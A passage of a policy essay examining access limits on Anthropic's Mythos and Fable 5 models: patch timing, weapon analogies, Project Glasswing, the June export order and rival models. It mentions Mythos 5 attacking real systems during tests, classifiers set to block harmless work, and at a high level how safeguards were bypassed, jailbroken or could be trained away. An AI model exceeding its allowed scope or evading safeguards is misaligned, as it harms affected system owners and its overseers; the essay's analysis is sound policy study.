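But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, as they could with the law firms' software. The last row assumes that they can build an exploit this way, with older tools, within five days of the patch. Users still take 40 days to install the patch, so exposure lasts at least 35 days, and giving the maker a head start of more than 19 days doesn't shorten it further.

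Faster patching has no such limit. If most users installed the patch in 10 days, exposure would last 24 days with no head start and five days with a 30-day head start.

A hospital that never patches is worse off with the long head start. If defenders get no head start, attackers can exploit the flaw from day 10. If defenders get 90 days, the patch comes out on day −66, and attackers who study it can exploit the flaw by day −61, 71 days sooner. Software that runs only on its maker's servers avoids this problem, because the maker can install the fix at once and need not publish it. A bank's internal systems are often like this, so a bank can benefit more from early access than the users of a program sold to thousands of companies.

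### Real patching times

The invented figures are close to some real ones. Anthropic found that serious flaws reported by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Installing patches takes longer. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the American telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. In the study, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

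The study also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber security agency lists because attackers are already using them, down from 38%. The data come from before the surge in AI bug-finding, so Mythos can't explain the decline. A growing workload may explain some of it, since the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than in the previous year, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Some programmes that reward people for reporting bugs, including curl's, have closed because they couldn't keep up.

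Researchers normally publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after its patch comes out, and Anthropic follows this convention. If the median repair takes 43 days, nearly half of the repairs are still unfinished when the details are published.

Attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, Google's security company, measures the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the latest figure at −7 days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before there was a patch.

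That average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days that stayed secret for months could lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit the typical flaw before its patch is out. Where attackers start a week before the patch is out, an organisation that takes 43 days to patch is exposed for about 50 days. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of flaws.

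So attackers probably do benefit first, at least against organisations that patch at the usual speed. But unlike a city facing a missile, many companies can protect themselves from a known exploit by installing a free update, and how long they take depends partly on how many people they assign to the job.

### Other comparisons of AI with weapons

Six months before Dimon spoke, Dario Amodei made a harsher comparison about a different product, advanced AI chips. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared selling them to China's ruling party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. He repeated the comparison at Davos that month and called the sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

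Amodei argues that chips are the tightest bottleneck in building powerful AI. China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity, and he expects the critical period of AI development to fall within those years. Like missiles and unlike models, chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and that customs officers can stop at a border. But Amodei was worried about strengthening a rival state, so this comparison does little to support Dimon's point about individuals.

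Another argument in the same essay is much closer to Dimon's. Amodei observes that people with the skill to cause mass destruction rarely want to, because they usually have careers and a lot to lose. A model that gives anyone expert ability would break this link between skill and restraint. He was writing mainly about biological weapons, though, and worried less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

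By June, Mythos had made Amodei more worried about cyber risks, but he still chose a milder comparison than Dimon's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that current AI was best compared to cars, aircraft or drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe releases, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought "weaponizable nuclear materials" might become the better analogy, perhaps soon. The aircraft comparison is convenient for a company that sells AI models, because aircraft, unlike missiles, are open to public use. It also fits a product with many legitimate users better than Dimon's comparison does.

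Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons altogether. In Patel's *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April, he called Amodei's comparison "lunacy" and said that comparing computing power to enriched uranium was "a lousy analogy". He also told a Stanford class that comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

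Huang's best argument is that refusing to sell something works only if the buyer can't get a substitute. China makes its own chips, has plenty of energy to run them and can make up for their lower quality by using more of them. A ban therefore shuts American companies out of a huge market and encourages Chinese developers to build everything around Chinese hardware, which they may later export to the rest of the world. He would rather the United States stay ahead and talk to China about uses of AI that neither country wants. He also thinks frightening people is itself harmful. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said in March, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

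His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that more chips mean better models and more copies of them, so even a partial shortage causes delay. American companies reached the level of Mythos first, and defenders could patch vulnerabilities before Chinese companies caught up. Huang agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese company got there first and spread such a model around the world. He also said that China can manage without Nvidia and that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better. Both can be true, but if the chips are better, going without them must slow Chinese developers somewhat. Huang also has a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia wants to sell the chips.

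Kapoor and Narayanan don't sell chips, and their objection applies more directly to Mythos. Controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, they required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent of uranium, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict those models too, and then their successors, which would give it a growing say over what people may publish.

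The US government once treated encryption software like a weapon. It restricted exports of the software and used an arms export law to open a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive action undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. This precedent is awkward for Dimon's comparison, but encryption mainly protects its users, whereas Mythos can also be used to attack other people.

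Their alternative is resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They had already made it their main approach to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In practice, this would mean rewarding people who report flaws and providing AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that can't afford their own. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly argues that limits on access concentrate power in a few Silicon Valley companies while efforts to strengthen infrastructure are underfunded.

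Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so their dispute with Dimon is mostly over what should happen during the delay. The exposure example favours their side, because beyond a certain point a longer head start brought no further benefit, while faster patching still helped. But resilience is harder to carry out, because it needs many organisations to act, while restricting one company's model takes a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at coordinating the action resilience needs.

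### Lock picks, explosives and pathogens

If Mythos is a poor match for a missile, another comparison may fit better, and each suggests a different policy. The mildest is with lock-picking tools, which locksmiths need and hobbyists enjoy. Many places let anyone own them and punish only people who use them, or intend to use them, for burglary. The equivalent policy for Mythos would be to sell it openly and prosecute hackers vigorously. But an exploit can work on every system with the same flaw, while a burglar has to break in to one building at a time and may be seen by the neighbours. The hacker may also live in a country whose police won't help.

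Explosives are a better comparison than missiles for deciding who should have access to Mythos. Mines and quarries need explosives, so governments commonly license buyers, require secure storage and keep records of sales. The equivalent for Mythos would be verified accounts, protected access and logs of each user's activity. A small quarry can qualify for a licence as well as a large one, and a small bank could likewise qualify for access to Mythos. But explosives don't protect the people they might hurt, so the comparison gives no reason to get Mythos to vulnerable organisations quickly.

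In this respect, Mythos is most like a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. Scientists study the pathogen to make vaccines against it, just as defenders study exploits to write and test patches, so banning it outright would leave everybody less safe. Laboratories vet their staff, but they also contain the pathogen and report accidents, because a trustworthy scientist can still let something escape. Mythos 5's attacks on real systems during tests were escapes of this kind. Dimon's comparison suggests rules about who may have the model, and the pathogen comparison adds rules about how they must handle it.

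The pathogen comparison exaggerates the likely number of deaths, since some pathogens could kill millions and cyberattacks rarely kill anyone. It also suits only the version of Mythos 5 that approved organisations use, because plenty of people want a model of that class for ordinary programming, while hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a use for a live virus. Amodei's comparison with aircraft fits Fable 5 better, since the public can use that model with safeguards on, and it would make testing before release the main precaution.

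## Who has been allowed to use Mythos

In Carlisle, Dimon defended the limits on Mythos as a way to ensure that somebody was controlling it. For most of 2026, only organisations on an approved list could use it. Anthropic drew up the list by itself in April, and the US government took it over for part of June. Since October, any security team or individual researcher has been able to apply for access.

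### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorgan was the only bank, and the others mostly make widely used software or equipment. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Once the free credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

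Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate programme. Most others had no formal way to apply, and Anthropic was still working on one in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company instead. Lobbying favours organisations that already have contacts at Anthropic, and small banks are unlikely to have them.

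At first it was also unclear how freely the partners could warn others about what they found. The website Virtual Uncle, citing Reuters, says Anthropic announced in May that the partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, including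 Japan, India, Germany and France but not Britain, though the list may be incomplete. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). FStech reported that by mid-July Anthropic had also given the model to Japan's largest banks.

This test favours suppliers of widely used software over the many small organisations that depend on it, which is sensible if the aim is to protect as many machines as possible for each user approved. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

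### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a week after Anthropic repeated that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from calling such a model too disruptive for the public to selling a version of it. Anthropic later said that it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been ready only shortly before the release.

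Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the user's requests and the model's answers. When a classifier blocks a request, the user is notified, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse afterwards.

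Suppose the programmers who wrote the law firms' document program use Fable 5. The classifiers let through a request to redesign a menu but block a request to search the code for security holes, because a thief might ask for the same thing. The classifiers also block a plainly harmful request for a script that collects every client's files.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers should usually get only answers that are of little use to an attacker. As a result, the model also turns down harmless work. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to another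 model.

Fable 5 was therefore a poor substitute for Mythos 5 if a small bank wanted to check its own systems. The bank's programmers could use Fable 5 to write software, but requests to search for vulnerabilities would go to Opus 4.8, which the bank could already use. But in September, Fable 5.1 began letting ordinary users search source code for flaws.

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was public for three days. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality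 as they logged in, so it cut everyone off.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It added that almost no new models could be released if the government held every developer to this standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government's side is harder to assess because its letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in any detail.

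Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government was also concerned about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

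- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Both rules concern exports, and using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as one. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give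 the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay answers that the deemed export rules exclude a program's compiled form, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make a compiled program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make a model one.

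The second ground is also narrower than the order, because it deals with spies from particular countries and the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown granted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for an order this broad. In a letter of 18 June released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the statute requires. On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later, which left a court little time to rule.

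The order also had little to do with the danger Dimon described, because it restricted access by nationality and he was worried about individuals. Its terms allowed American criminals to keep using Fable 5 while barring Canadian hospitals.

### The return of both models

The government eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex to the letter named more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but it did not help users of Fable 5. A source told Reuters that many of the institutions were Fortune 500 companies. The list was roughly half as long as before the shutdown, when about 200 firms could use Mythos, according to The Next Web (2026).

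On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

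Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates each method by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon report justified a shutdown.

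### Who had Mythos 5 when Dimon spoke

News reports give different impressions of who had access on 15 July. Reuters wrote that the government had removed its restrictions on both models, which could suggest that all the earlier users had regained access. Quartz wrote that only a limited group of American organisations had Mythos 5 and that wider access was still under discussion.

The letters and Anthropic's statements largely reconcile the two reports. Reuters was right about the law, since nobody had needed a licence after 30 June, but Quartz came closer to describing who had access in practice. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing members, in the US and abroad. A notice added to the same page on 1 July says simply that access to both models "is now restored",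 which may have caused some of the confusion.

Quartz's account was slightly out of date, though. Seers's article *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters on 14 July, the day before Dimon spoke, that the company had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. So on the day of the summit the public had only Fable 5, while the users of Mythos were the American institutions approved in June and some foreign organisations, whose names and number Anthropic did not give.

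Other Glasswing members may still have had access to Mythos Preview, the April version. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview unless the company had already withdrawn it.

Dimon credited the government with limiting the model, but by then no order was in force. Anthropic was holding Mythos 5 back in consultation with officials who had kept the power to step in again. That was still government control, though much less formal than his remark implied.

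### Access from August to December

Anthropic widened access to Mythos again in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that defenders could use the model's security skills through products from Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for developers of open-source software. At the start of September, it released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

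The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applications. Its Cyber Verification Program had previously relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for security professionals. It now covered Mythos 5.1 as well, and Mythos 5.2 joined it in November. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
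|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

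The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, the level Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members to. Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence of their skill, such as professional certificates or published research, and must run background checks on staff. All three levels forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, though some organisations are exempt.

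Four months after Dimon warned about giving Mythos to individuals, individuals could apply to use its newest version. Anyone doing independent security research can apply on an ordinary paid plan. They need a passport or another government photo ID, and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

This is much narrower than the broad release Dimon had in mind, because individuals get only the defensive level and writing exploits is reserved for higher levels. But the boundary is blurry, because Defense Access includes checking whether a flaw is real, and a working exploit is often the best proof. A classifier has to distinguish checking flaws from writing exploits, and Anthropic warns that it still sometimes blocks permitted work. The ID check may deter criminals who don't want to give Anthropic their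 names, but it doesn't reveal intent, so someone with a clean record and bad intentions could pass it.

### Banks with and without access

Dimon's assurance about small American banks concerned the government's motives. Very few of those banks can have had the model in July, because the country has more than 4,000 banks and the June list had a little over 100 institutions from all industries. Anthropic had no public application process for Mythos 5 at the time. FStech, Reuters and Quartz quote no small bank in their reports of his speech, so those reports don't show how many wanted access or were affected by not having it.

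In July, a small bank could still scan its code with Claude Security, which used Opus 4.8, and install the patches that resulted from other companies' use of Mythos. Since October it has also been able to apply for Defense Access in its own right. The published terms set no minimum size, but organisations are asked to confirm that their staff log in with more than one proof of identity and that they replace the access keys for their software at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys. A bank with two or three technical staff may find these conditions a nuisance, but they also protect its access from theft.

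British banks complained more openly. Harriet Rees, who became the finance ministry's "AI champion" for the sector in January, told Reuters that very few banks in Britain had Mythos. A week earlier, the head of one of the country's largest banks had said the big British lenders still had no date for getting it. Rees said the limited access was a reason for Britain to build its own models and computing infrastructure and to seek out AI companies in countries such as France and China, adding that "we don't have two years here."

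Her case rests on the risk that a foreign supplier could cut Britain off from any product its banks rely on, whether or not Mythos is exceptionally dangerous. But building a national AI industry takes years, and a bank with an unpatched flaw needs help sooner. In a speech the same day, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for a quicker step, more cooperation from the United States on the risks of advanced models. He wanted this because no country can seal itself off from computer systems that cross its borders.

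Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos in early July, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. TechCrunch lists six euro-area countries in the June extension, so organisations there could qualify even though the banks had no access. On 7 July the European Central Bank nevertheless told the largest banks to prepare for attacks by such models. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, gave them until 31 October to submit plans.

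*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) asked banks to back their intentions with money, staff and deadlines. Banks were to patch faster, watch their networks more closely, protect internet-facing systems and make sure their suppliers could keep up. In the longer term they were to replace old software and rehearse recovering from a large attack. Buch postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February so that staff could concentrate on this work. She also called the threat a long-term shift, whereas Dimon had described it in May as temporary.

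The letter does not mention Mythos, and a bank can take most of the steps in it without the model. Frank Elderson, Buch's deputy, addressed banks' lack of access more directly. According to Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*, he told banks that not having the model made the threat worse but did not excuse inaction, because attackers might soon have something similar. The French company Mistral was in talks to offer European banks its own tool for finding flaws.

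Neither nationality nor size fully explains which banks had access to Mythos. Japan's largest banks had it while Britain's did not, and the largest lenders in the euro area were left waiting alongside small ones. Anthropic published general criteria for the June extension but not its reasons for choosing one bank over another, so it is hard to check Dimon's assurance that nobody meant to shut out small banks.

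### Do repairs by a few protect everyone?

The argument against selective access is that it gives the best tools to organisations that were already the best defended. A regional hospital or a small bank, with only a handful of people to look for flaws, would gain more from Mythos than a bank like JPMorgan, which has hundreds. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned that in the near term organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Those with the fewest security staff would presumably be overwhelmed first.

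Anthropic replies that organisations share most of their software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the patch is available to everyone who runs the program. A small bank therefore doesn't need Mythos to search Windows, and thousands of banks searching it separately would mostly find the same flaws. This is why Glasswing began with suppliers, and it is a good reason to prefer them when places are scarce.

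The reply works for the law firms if the company that makes their document program is a member and patches the missing check. If it isn't a member, Mythos's repairs to a firm's browser and operating system don't help, because the hole is in the document program. Giving the firm access to the model might not help much either, because the firm may not have the source code.

Many small banks are in a similar position because they rent their main systems from specialist suppliers. Giving Mythos to those suppliers may help these banks most. This supports Dimon's claim that the limits need not hurt small banks, but only if the right suppliers have access. Suppliers would still miss problems in what a bank has built or set up itself, such as a former employee's account left open or a test machine connected to the internet.

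Patches also have to be installed, and a bank that takes months to do this needs staff or a better supplier more than it needs access to Mythos.

The reply is therefore a good defence of starting with a few dozen suppliers in April, but a weaker one of keeping the list short. Anthropic seems to agree, since it estimated that hundreds of thousands would need such tools. The programme it opened in October partly addresses the complaint, though small banks had to wait six months for it.

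### Who should decide

Anthropic alone decided in April who could use Mythos. It knew the model better than anyone else and could act without waiting for Congress. It can also see how approved users behave and remove those who break its rules. But it sells the product it is rationing, so it may find it hard to refuse a large customer or to favour a small bank that will spend little. It also has no duty to treat a British bank like an American one. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from the private and public sectors, might eventually be better suited to this kind of work.

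The government's order of 12 June also had the advantage of speed, and officials may know things about foreign spies that a company doesn't. Benno Kass, a spokesman for the Commerce Department, defended the two weeks of talks as fast work that protected security and America's lead in AI. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

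When the government decides access by order, nobody can predict the next order. Ten days before it shut down Fable 5, the administration issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme, under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the June letter made the scheme compulsory in practice. They also note that Lutnick's final letter gave no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

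Allies had even less say. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the US approach volatile and pointed out that defenders worldwide can use such models. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the June list a practical interim step, but warned that the longer American companies lacked a way to release new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up.

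OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to customers the administration had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". The government was in effect choosing customers for two competing companies, under an executive order that described the arrangement as voluntary.

A law could set the terms in advance. Anthropic argued for one while obeying the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step within the existing rules, in which the department would publish the technical features that make a model a concern so that every developer would know whether its next model qualified.

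Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law requiring the developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

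David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and it has worked closely with the officials who would write the rules. It also sells itself as careful, so it would benefit from a law that made advanced models look dangerous.

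But the same law would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which is a lot to risk for an advantage over smaller rivals. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the rules applied to every developer. If they covered only the few with the most powerful models, a start-up would face little extra cost until it became one of them. His charge could also be made against the arrangement that existed without a law, in which one company and a few officials decided privately who could have Mythos. A well-connected company can turn private talks to its advantage at least as easily as published rules.

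But Amodei's plan would not have answered the banks' complaint. It deals with whether a developer may train or release a model, and a model could pass every test and still go to large American banks months before anyone else. To settle this, a law would also need to cover access, for example by requiring published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a way to appeal. The October programme already has criteria and, for most applicants, a target date. It has no outside appeal, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

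## Whether access can stay limited

Dimon's fourth premise is that somebody can control access to Mythos. Anthropic has mostly kept the model from people it hasn't approved, though one group gained access on the first day. But Anthropic can't stop other companies from building similar models, and some of those companies give theirs away. So even if the approved list works as intended, individuals could still get these abilities, which was Dimon's worry.

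### Unapproved users and theft

A small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, based partly on screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and the group used it to guess where to find the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when the story came out and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond one supplier's systems, according to The Next Web.

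The group apparently did no damage, but the case casts some doubt on Dimon's premise. Its members were private individuals who seem to have relied more on an insider and a good guess than on hacking skill, and they kept their access for two weeks. They got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and a list of approved customers doesn't cover suppliers.

Theft of the model itself would be much worse than what happened with the forum group, which only had access that Anthropic can withdraw. Mythos's weights are stored in files, and someone who copied them could run the model on their own computers. They could train away its refusals, and Anthropic could neither cut them off nor see what they asked for.

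The most likely thief is a state or a rich criminal group, because the files are very large and running them takes expensive computers. Individuals would benefit mainly if the thief sold or published the files. The spread of free models also reduces what a thief gains. If the best free model is six months behind the leading one, a thief who steals the leading model gets its capabilities about six months before a free model offers them.

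### Getting past the safeguards

Individuals can also try to get dangerous help from a public model by defeating its safeguards, which was the government's concern about Fable 5 in June. While a model runs on its maker's computers, the maker can respond to such failures by adding a filter or closing an account. OpenAI described similar protections for GPT-5.6 that month, including a larger model that reviews the conversation in higher-risk cases and can withhold the answer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had used 700,000 GPU hours attacking its own system to find weaknesses, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years.

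Someone may still find a way past a model's safeguards, and a company can fix only the failures it learns about. But safeguards differ greatly in strength. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple methods of getting past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the methods, so the result doesn't show that Claude would resist more inventive attacks.

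GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Even excellent safeguards would have given limited protection, because users can retrain such a model until it stops refusing.

### Rivals from American companies

OpenAI nearly matched the first Mythos within a month. On 30 April AISI published results for GPT-5.5, which finished the institute's 32-step company network test in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) implied by calling the models nearly equal. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview,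 was already generally available.

GPT-5.5 was further behind Mythos Preview than it had looked, because AISI had tested the early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's May round, the stronger version succeeded six times in ten and GPT-5.5 three. OpenAI also had a restricted model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which finished the network in its best attempt, according to a chart in The Decoder. By 23 June, OpenAI had made that model more capable and more permissive, and it beat Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

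Public models reached the stronger version's score on the network by 23 July at the latest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published that day, reports that four publicly released closed models had finished the network, the most capable in six or seven of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't name the models, but one may be Anthropic's Fable 5. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and UK AISI, its British counterpart, switch off such models' safeguards before testing, so ordinary customers may not have been able to use this ability to attack someone by that date.

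In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the next rival to Mythos, while the administration built a system for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 approved companies received a preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the model was below the highest level on the company's own risk scale because, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, it had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one.

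OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), so the restriction lasted 13 days. Developers took slightly longer than that, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The delay gave officials a chance to examine the model, but it can't have given defenders much time to fix anything.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to reconcile with Dimon's premise because their makers can't take them back, and can't monitor private copies or ban anyone from using them. There are still good reasons to publish them. A hospital can run one without sending its data to another company, and researchers can study how it works.

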